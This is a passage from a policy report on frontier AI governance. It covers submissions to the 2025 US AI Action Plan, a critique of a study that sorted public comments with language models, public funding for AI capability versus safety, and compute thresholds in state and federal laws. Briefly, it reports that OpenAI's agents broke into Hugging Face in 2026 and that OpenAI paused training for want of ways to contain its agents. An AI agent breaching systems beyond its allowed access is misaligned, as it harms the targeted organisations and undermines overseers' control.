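The government would first need the means to gather that evidence. Anthropic asked it to keep the AI Safety Institute and give its testers access to classified computing facilities. It also wanted NIST to write national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies, the military and developers. To show why this was urgent, the company disclosed that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also tested the Chinese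 model R1. It judged that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities, but R1 answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious.

Anthropic did not define how much evidence would trigger the duty to test. It asked for at least as much support for capability as its competitors did. It proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, when it expected training one frontier model to require about five gigawatts. It also wanted tighter export controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. Such controls make it harder for China to build dangerous models, and they also serve Anthropic's commercial interest by holding back its Chinese competitors.

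The Institute for Progress (IFP) was more worried about theft. It argued in its submission that developers spend too little on security because they are racing one another. Protecting a model from China's best state-backed hackers takes money and time, so a company that does it alone may fall behind its rivals, even though the theft of a model would harm the whole country.

IFP proposed that the government support data center construction on the condition that companies meet strict security standards. The government would choose "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build data center clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and would help them with permits, equipment and finance for power plants. Competitors who wanted the same help would have the same security costs, so good security would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. IFP also wanted the Defense Department to build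 a pilot data center that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. It believed that no AI training site was yet that secure.

Such standards would protect a model from theft but would not show what it can do, so IFP wanted the AI Safety Institute to focus on national security, assess unreleased American and foreign models, and report directly to senior officials. IFP did not ask for a law requiring developers to submit their models. It also proposed a "grand challenge" in interpretability, which defense agencies could coordinate and which would be comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project.

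The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted mandatory audits by outsiders, which its *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) presents as the cornerstone of its proposals. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) calls today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The group also wanted a government definition of frontier AI, and simulated emergencies in which developers would have to respond to AI-driven attacks. It thought there was already enough evidence for mandatory testing, while Anthropic thought that evidence might arrive soon.

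The large developers also responded jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The response described the science of AI safety and security as "still nascent" and asked the government to keep investing in it (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Members with very different views of regulation may have been able to agree on this because companies that favor mandatory tests want the tests to be better, while those that oppose them can object that a legal duty based on unreliable tests may cost a lot and reveal little.

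The Center for Data Innovation, the Center for a New American Security, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all proposed a national database of AI incidents, Just Security reports. CSET also proposed legal protection for employees of frontier developers who report dangerous practices. Officials had the database proposals more than a year and a half before the Super Intelligence Force began work on a reporting protocol in October 2026.

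### Openness

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Meta called such open models "the foundation of continued U.S. leadership" and opposed export controls on their weights because it thought the controls would only help China. IBM argued that openness improves safety because people are more likely to find and repair a model's biases and vulnerabilities when more of them can examine it. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, wanted the federal government to prioritize open models in its own work.

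Companies disagreed with one another about restricting open models. Meta said the government should not restrict them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, agreed and proposed voluntary standards for releasing them safely. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights. OpenAI, which already sold access to closed models, called the question of open or closed a "false choice" and said that the country needed both.

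Open weights make it easier for outsiders to inspect a model, but they also let people remove its safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, so IFP supported open models in general but wanted to secure those with strong offensive capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. This division seems sensible, but it requires someone to test each model thoroughly before its developer publishes the weights.

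### Rights and redress

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was concerned with harm that AI systems were already doing to individuals. Its submission, quoted by Carvão and colleagues, listed wrongful arrests, denied loans, lost jobs, worse healthcare and barriers to housing. It wanted legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments. A technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, asked for records of data and decisions that would let people trace how a system reached a result.

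The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, focused on government purchasing. It wanted agencies to notify the public and accept comments before acquiring AI tools, so that outsiders could identify "bogus products" and unsuitable uses. CDT also warned against wasting tax money on tools that do not work, and called for independent oversight of AI in national security and intelligence. EFF valued state legislatures' work on fairness, which many companies wanted federal law to override.

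Most of these duties would fall on agencies and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. Developers training a new frontier model would face relatively few demands, apart from records of their data and testing. A government could grant many of these requests without giving up much frontier capability, so they don't fit well with the usual view that safety comes at the expense of innovation.

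Nearly all the submissions supported safety in some sense, but they meant different things by it. Anthropic's national security tests would check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, while IFP worried that its weights could be stolen. A model could pass those tests and be well guarded, and the Leadership Conference would still consider it unsafe if police used it to pick out suspects and it wrongly pointed to people in some neighborhoods more often than in others. For Microsoft's customers, safety would also depend on whether the model worked reliably in their own offices. True Ventures proposed a "SAFETY Act for AI" that would instead limit companies' liability.

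### What the Harvard study can and cannot measure

Carvão and colleagues tried to measure these differences across the whole set of comments. They read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies, four from venture capital organizations and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort every comment by type of submitter and assign it up to two of six "AI worldviews". The six were accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk.

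After a few corrections by hand, the study had 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society". The model discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The study concluded that industry as a whole favors light regulation and federal preemption, while civil society cares more about accountability and is generally open to rules. It also found industry divided, with OpenAI, Meta and Amazon on the accelerationist side, Microsoft and IBM more concerned with trust, and Anthropic an exception in advocating safety.

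The close reading supports much of this, but the automated sorting is harder to interpret. The "Civil Society" category included individuals, universities and campaign groups, but also state and local governments, trade associations of every kind and any large company outside the technology sector. JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce were in it. Under the same rules, it also included any advocacy group that wanted fewer restrictions. For example, Alliance for the Future's *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) argues for "permissionless" AI development.

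About 95 percent of the "Civil Society" category consists of individuals, most of whom wrote about copyright. About 750 organizations of any kind sent comments, and the study counted 265 of them as technology companies or investors, which leaves at most roughly 490 organizations in a category of 9,318. Any average for the category therefore describes worried artists and their supporters far better than EFF or the Leadership Conference.

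The study's treatment of short comments adds to the problem. IFP judged more than 90 percent of the individual submissions, which would be over 8,300 comments, to be extremely short, negative in tone and without substance. The Harvard model discarded only 485. Both decisions are defensible, since a single sentence against unlicensed training is an opinion even if it is not a policy proposal. But under IFP's standard, the study's civil society group would be less than a fifth of its current size and have a different mix of views.

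The model's instructions, which the researchers published in full, also influence the results. The model is to classify a comment as a national security hawk if it "emphasizes American AI leadership" in the context of international competition. Companies with very different aims used such language because the government had asked how to sustain American dominance. The instructions also list "maintain global dominance" and "compete with China" as typical phrases of accelerationists. Comments about American leadership are not to be labeled responsible AI unless they clearly focus on fairness or ethics, even if they discuss risk or accountability. A company that wanted careful testing to stay ahead of China could therefore be classified as a hawk because of its wording.

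The researchers checked the sorting with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time and on worldview about 85 percent of the time. The study does not define agreement on worldview, which matters because each comment could have two labels. Two models that picked pairs of labels at random would agree 60 percent of the time if sharing at least one label counts, and about 7 percent of the time if both must match. The researchers also refined the instructions after this comparison, so the 85 percent figure appears to describe an earlier version of them. Agreement shows only that the models read the comments similarly, and both could be making the same mistakes.

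Some of the study's evidence from individual submissions also needs checking. It quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but the version Anthropic published makes the weaker claim that the theft "could significantly harm" that regime. The study also says that Amazon views openness as a vulnerability, but the quoted words are about using AI for cyber defense and do not mention open models. Many other quotations support the main contrast between industry and rights groups, so these errors do not undermine it, but they are a reason to check the submissions before relying on the study for any one company's position.

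The comments came from people who had heard about the request and cared enough to write, so they are not the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that the study calls them. Polls with proper samples, such as Gallup's survey of spring 2025, are a better guide to what Americans think. The comments are more useful as a record of what organized groups wanted and how they argued for it.

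### Which requests reached the plan

When the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, the International Association of Privacy Professionals compared it with the 755 comments from organizations. Many organizations had asked for AI education and worker training, investment in data centers and the electricity grid, and cooperation between government and industry, and the plan included all of these. Many had also praised NIST's voluntary framework. The plan gave NIST a large role, although the agency was to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

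The plan omitted three of the organizations' most common priorities. It gave no guidance on copyright, which was also the main concern of nearly all the individual commenters. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump opposed copyright enforcement strict enough to hold back innovation. The plan also did not propose a federal privacy law, and it set no limits on high-risk uses of AI, although many commenters wanted regulation based on risk, somewhat like the European Union's.

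For frontier models, the plan adopted more of the support developers wanted than of the duties some submitters had proposed. It included testing for national security risks, as Anthropic and IFP had asked, but made developers' participation voluntary, as OpenAI preferred. It did not include the mandatory audits that the Center for AI Policy had proposed. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and continued to call for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development.

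IAPP regarded some of the plan's contents as the administration's own ideas, including the campaign against "woke AI" and the instruction to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. But OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the Business Roundtable had all asked in their comments for federal action against a patchwork of state laws, so the funding instruction was similar to what they wanted. Preemption requires an act of Congress, as OpenAI had noted, so the plan used funding to discourage state rules, which was as far as the president could go without Congress.

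A request may match the plan without having influenced it. The administration had made energy supply a priority from its first day, before anyone commented, and Anthropic praised it for doing so. Companies that knew what officials wanted had good reason to ask for it. With 4,784 recommendations in the comments and more than 90 actions in the plan, many were also bound to match, even if the comments had no influence.

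Industry had other ways to reach officials. Associated Press' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as leaning heavily on Silicon Valley's ideas. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said Big Tech interests had written it. The institute helped organize a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which more than 90 organizations, including labor unions and consumer groups, launched the day before the official one. If these critics are right about the industry's influence, private access may explain it better than the comments do.

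Better evidence of influence would be a proposal in the plan that few others had made and that the administration had not previously favored. IFP's interpretability challenge comes fairly close. IFP suggested that defense agencies coordinate the research, and the plan gave the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency a program on interpretability. But IFP's own database shows that others had also recommended funding that agency to make AI more explainable and robust. Without drafts of the plan or accounts from the people who wrote it, one can say only that IFP's proposal may have helped.

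Copyright was by far the most common subject of the comments, but the plan did not mention it, so the number of people who asked for something clearly did not determine what went in. That is reasonable, since a consultation is not a vote, but thousands of individuals took part and received no answer in the plan on the subject they cared about.

### How positions moved in 2026

OpenAI's position changed most. In March 2025 it wanted a voluntary partnership for developers. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

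OpenAI wanted a single national framework in 2025 mainly to escape varying state laws, and a mandatory federal law could serve the same purpose if Congress made it displace them. How much OpenAI has conceded therefore depends on what such a law would replace. A federal duty to test models would add to safety where states require nothing, but it might reduce safety if it overrode stronger state rules.

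Anthropic's change follows more directly from its earlier position. In 2025 it wanted testing to become mandatory if evidence of critical national security risks appeared, and in April 2026 its Mythos Preview provided such evidence. By that autumn, Amodei was calling for slower development and binding federal rules.

Both companies have commercial reasons to want binding rules. A company that has already decided to test its models carefully would like its competitors to bear the same cost, and a general slowdown makes it harder for newer companies to catch up. Andreessen Horowitz's objection from 2025 still applies, because large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff that startups cannot. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only the most capable models, because most startups build products on models trained by others. A duty to test frontier models would affect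 these startups mainly through higher prices.

Rights groups are dissatisfied for a different reason. Even a strict law on testing frontier models would do little for someone denied a loan because of a bank's biased AI system. If Congress required developers to test for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, it would still not meet most of the requests that the Leadership Conference and EFF made in 2025.

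## How governments support frontier capability

American developers asked the Trump administration mainly for things their investors cannot supply, such as building permits and lighter rules. Most other countries have no leading developer, and their governments spend money on chips, data and shares in young companies, partly in the hope of creating one.

### Rules, permits and power

Lighter rules can let a company release a model sooner and keep more engineers on capability work, because it does not have to write a report or wait for approval. The government spends almost nothing, and any harm falls on the people the rules would have protected. The Trump administration's instruction to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money is one example. A narrower version is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes some rules while companies try out a product under supervision.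 Britain is exploring one for AI agents that defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this early work as part of a £60 million cyber defense program.

When a data center can open depends on permits and power. Britain has designated five AI Growth Zones, where it wants to speed up planning and grid connections, and has set up a unit to get data centers built faster. It has also committed £2 billion to expand the country's computing capacity twenty-fold by 2030, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. Governments can't easily target faster permits at frontier development, because the same data center can train a new model or run an existing one for customers.

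### Public computing power

A government can also pay for computing power that researchers and companies share. The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centers large enough to train very large models. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, call for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. When complete, a medium site must have computing power equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a large one at least 100,000.

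*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) divides the plan's headline figure of €30 billion into about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion that the EU expects from private investors. The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion, which is €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one. Up to €4 billion more depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states must at least match whatever the EU pays.

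The EU and member states will buy computing time at an agreed price for five years, starting when a site is ready to operate, so none of this money pays for construction up front. This makes the gigafactories also an example of procurement, in which the government helps an industry by promising to be its customer. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this "public money as guaranteed demand". Such a promise can help a company borrow, but the firm commitment to a medium site, including the national share, covers at most 5 percent of the cost, based on EuroHPC JU's estimate that a gigafactory costs at least €4 to 5 billion.

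Some potential bidders doubt that the plan makes business sense. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports anonymous complaints that few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models, and that the public contribution leaves out the cost of buildings, staff and electricity. The bidders also object to an equal split between training and using models, because they say demand is closer to 30 percent training and 70 percent use. They seem to have misread the tender, where the equal split is between development platforms and ready-made AI services and applies only to the time that public bodies buy from medium sites.

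The competition to build the EU's AI gigafactories is still open, but its timetable has slipped. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists Telefónica, Orange and Telia among the companies in bidding groups, though Deutsche Telekom remained wary of the economics. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, because member states needed time to settle their budgets. The deadline for large sites is now December 30, 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The European Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and a site may take up to 18 months after that to open.

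Even then, a gigafactory may not produce a frontier model. In its first phase, a medium site needs the equivalent of only 25,000 H100s, about the same as JUPITER, the EU's most powerful existing AI factory. A large training run also needs many chips working together for a long time, and operators only have to make their "best efforts" to give public users that kind of access.

### National laboratories

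US national laboratories have supercomputers, scientific instruments and decades of research data that AI companies lack. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, aims to speed up science by combining these with the companies' models on a Department of Energy platform. Developers may benefit indirectly, because working with scientists on hard problems shows them where their models fail.

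About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar contributions, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month's awards included $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

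The $5 billion includes datasets and research facilities as well as grants, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, which FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* says would pay for several AI supercomputers, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft would instead provide roughly $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Until Congress agrees on a budget, the department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that runs to December 11.

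The administration meanwhile proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, welcomed Genesis but pointed out that the foundation had funded research behind today's AI for decades. The proposed cut, $4.8 billion in a single year, is nearly as large as the whole federal commitment to Genesis. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Either way, a large new AI program does not necessarily mean more public research overall.

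### Money for domestic models

South Korea supports model developers most directly. In June 2025 it began a competition to build Korean models that reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. Teams receive government chips and face elimination at each stage. Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and the government plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. An official estimated that renting the chips provided for the second half of 2026 would cost about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won ($90 million) in total (안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*).

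The competition rewards usability as well as capability. In August the government eliminated Motif Technologies, whose model ranked tenth in the world on one benchmark index and first among those from outside the United States and China. According to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026), benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and Motif fell behind on usability. These criteria are defensible if the aim is a model that Korean businesses will adopt, but they seem poorly suited to catching up with the frontier.

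The science ministry has since decided that catching up needs a separate program. Its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap had widened since Mythos Preview appeared in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The government has proposed 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for 2027, with about 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. The state would invest by taking equity, and companies must match its money, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The National Assembly still has to approve the budget. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives March 2027 as the start date and says it is unclear how the two efforts will divide the work.

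Britain has chosen to invest in many smaller companies. Its Sovereign AI Unit runs a £500 million venture fund, to which the Treasury added £60 million in October 2026. Investments are usually £1 million to £10 million, according to the UK Sovereign AI Fund. Support also includes visa decisions within a working day and up to a million hours of chip time per startup (*AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, from DSIT, Britain's technology department). That is a lot of chip time for a startup, but a gigafactory with 25,000 chips would use that much in 40 hours. In November the fund invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). Specialized models and better chips are more realistic goals for a fund of this size than a British rival to OpenAI.

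ITPro also reports that some of the unit's staff will come from UK AISI. Governments have few people who understand frontier models, so a capability program and a testing institute can compete for employees even when their budgets are separate.

### Access to data

Data is usually the cheapest of these inputs for a government to supply because public bodies already hold much of it, but it has to be made usable. Gil told FedScoop that offering a dataset for download does not make it ready for AI, and that Genesis teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard. The British fund helps its startups access data. South Korea's 800 billion won is by far the largest sum for data among these programs, and the only one specifically for training a frontier model.

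### Public money for capability and for testing

India's spending on AI capability and safety can be compared most directly because both are in one budget. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The largest share, about 44 percent, went to computing power, while "Safe and trusted AI" received 20.46 crore rupees, or 0.2 percent.

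| | Capability | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission: over $5 billion in commitments | AI Safety Institute, now CAISI: up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
| European Union | Gigafactories: €1 billion firm, up to €4 billion more from the next budget | AI Office: about €9 million in contracts for outside help with assessing risks, offered in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Fund: £560 million; computing capacity: £2 billion by 2030 | UK AISI: £120 million on top of its existing budget |
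| South Korea | Frontier program: 4.7 trillion won proposed for 2027 | None of the 4.7 trillion won; the AI Safety Institute is separate |
| India | IndiaAI Mission: 10,372 crore rupees over five years, including the safety money | 20.46 crore rupees for safe and trusted AI |

The figures in the two columns are not comparable enough to give precise ratios. The American testing figure covers one year, while the Indian figures cover five. The American and European testing figures are also older than the capability figures beside them, and the European one covers only part of the AI Office's spending. Some of the capability money has only been proposed, and the British fund may recover some of its money by selling shares.

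The gap between government spending on AI capability and on safety is still very wide in the United States, the European Union and India, and much narrower in Britain. Training a frontier model takes a huge data center, while testing one takes a small expert team, some computing power and access to the model, so a wide gap does not prove that a government neglects safety. It matters more whether its safety institute can examine every important model before release, and an institute with a few million dollars a year will struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want.

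Private investment exceeds the public money in many of these programs. British AI startups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, twelve times the fund's original size. Private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money for the gigafactories. The Genesis Mission is an exception, since the federal commitment is twice what companies have promised. That comparison leaves out what those companies spend on their own models.

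### Support with conditions

A government can attach safety terms to any of this support without a new law. It might require tests before it signs a contract, or strong security before it provides chips.

The gigafactory tender is the most detailed current example. Sites must comply with the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and an EU-controlled company must lead each project. Operators must screen everyone who wants to use the chips, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site. If a deal with a foreign organization raises security concerns, a public oversight body must approve it first. Sensitive work, such as research with military uses, requires extra cybersecurity.

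These conditions resemble the Institute for Progress's proposal to give data centers faster permits in return for better security. The EU's conditions control who can use the chips and access the data, but they do not add a test of what models trained on those chips can do. The AI Act applies to European developers wherever they train. No operator has signed a contract yet, so nobody knows how strictly the EU will enforce the terms.

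South Korea has already considered safety when deciding which teams to support. The science ministry said its evaluators rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management, and LG advanced to the next stage. The ministry did not publish the teams' individual scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether these ratings affected the result. Scoring safety is also weaker than requiring it, because a team can make up for poor risk management with better results on other criteria.

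The US government has so far used its buying power more firmly to address political bias than to address dangerous capabilities. Tying the voluntary early access in the June 2026 order to federal contracts would be a modest step that would reach companies that want to sell to the military and intelligence agencies.

In Britain, AI companies also provide some support to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and UK AISI needs developers' agreement to test their models. The government may hesitate to make demands of companies that it both examines and relies on.

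Conditions on government support work only if developers want the support more than they dislike the terms. Korean teams that depend on government chips have a strong reason to accept. The largest American developers can buy their own chips, so a condition on public computing power would barely affect them. A condition on federal land or contracts might affect them more. In Europe, bidders already doubt the value of the offer, and each new condition makes it less attractive.

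### Safety research as a capability goal

Some safety research makes models more capable in practice. Companies cannot give even a clever agent long or important tasks if it sometimes ignores its instructions. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them good at following instructions, and that method grew partly out of safety research. Poor control can also stop development. When OpenAI paused some internal training in 2026, better ways of containing its agents might have let the work continue.

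A government that cares mainly about winning therefore has a reason to fund such research. The Action Plan made that case for the armed forces. HM Treasury argues on economic grounds that protection against AI-enabled threats gives investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourages businesses to adopt AI.

Government spending on this research is hard to measure because budgets combine it with other things. Britain's October package contains £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defense, which protect the country from attacks but do little to make models more reliable. The remaining £120 million goes to UK AISI and has to cover testing and technical standards as well as research.

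Research that makes agents easier to control also makes them easier to sell, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. They have less reason to look for dangers that customers would never notice, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Public money probably adds more when it funds research into these dangers, even though that research does less for a country's lead.

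## Which models and developers the rules cover

A safety requirement has to specify whom it covers, because a duty that suits the developer of the world's most capable model would be pointless for a shop that uses a chatbot to answer emails. Lawmakers usually do this with a threshold, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as a rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US banking law, for example, requires closer supervision of banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

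Risk usually rises gradually, so any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A lower threshold protects against more risks but burdens more companies. Moving the threshold can therefore change a law as much as rewriting the duties it imposes.

California's legislators narrowed SB 53, their 2025 law on frontier models. To answer opponents, they raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also excluded models below a computing-power threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A developer with $300 million in revenue is therefore exempt from the heavier duties on large developers.

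### Counting operations

Most of these laws start from training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate in advance with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

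Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³)). That is nine times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but just under the 10²⁶ that American laws and bills use. Doubling the training data to 60 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.8 × 10²⁶, above both thresholds.

A medium-sized EU gigafactory would have 25,000 H100 chips in its first phase. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a training run using all of them would pass the EU threshold in under two weeks and the American threshold in about four months.

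N counts only the parameters used for each token, because many large models send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. OpenAI cited R1 in 2025 as evidence that America's lead was shrinking, yet the model probably fell below both the EU and US thresholds.

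### The thresholds in law

American states have largely copied one another. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that they are in the signed law.

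New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models (JD Supra). The state then adopted California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A Utah bill with the same thresholds failed in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

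In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also began with the $500 million test, in the discussion draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). They changed the test in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which combines revenue with spending on AI development and adds a tier for very large developers.

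| Rule | Status | Training compute | Size of developer | Capability or impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ by default | No test | Regulator may also consider benchmarks, number of users and other measures |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No test |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties from $500 million in annual revenue | No test |
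| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No test |
| South Korea's enforcement decree | In force | At least 10²⁶ | No test for the safety duties | Also considers how advanced the technology is and the risk to people |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Over 10²⁶ | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months | No test |

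Under the American rules, any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has some basic duties, and larger developers have more. In the FRONTIER Act, each tier adds to the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

These federal numbers may still change. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the start of December. She had released a summary but not the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

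### How many models and companies are covered

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed each threshold. By June 2025 the research organization Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and there must be considerably more by now.

The American threshold covers far fewer models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful exceed 10²⁶, and cites analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which would mean the number nearly doubling every year between those dates. The projections depend on developers buying computing power at roughly the recent pace, but even with much slower growth, the threshold would eventually cover models well behind the frontier.

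The rules cover fewer developers than models, because one developer may train several models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the developers that the original $500 million test would cover. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is five to ten large developers. The number is uncertain partly because the state laws also apply to foreign developers, including Chinese ones, whose models are available to users in those states. Alibaba and Tencent each earn far more than $500 million, so either would count as large if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

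Most businesses that use AI fall outside these rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. A startup that sells a legal assistant built on someone else's model therefore has no duties under that law, however many customers it has.

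### What compute fails to measure

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train at first, and that number halves every year. After one year, a developer could build a model with that capability without exceeding the American threshold. After five years, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. The model would be as dangerous as the original, and more people could afford to train it.

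Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, can produce similar capability with less computing power. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power to train. The amended definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine describes it, depends only on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes, makes training operations harder to count. The California, Illinois and federal texts all add reinforcement learning and other later training to the original run. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore cross 10²⁶ if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. But much of that computing power goes into generating attempts, many of which the developer may discard. The definitions do not specify whether discarded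 attempts count, or whether a developer must include the operations another model used to write training data, so two careful companies could reach different totals for the same work.

None of these definitions counts inference compute, the operations a trained model uses to answer a question. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were shifting computing power from training to inference. A model that can work on a problem for hours may be able to do things one would not expect from its training compute.

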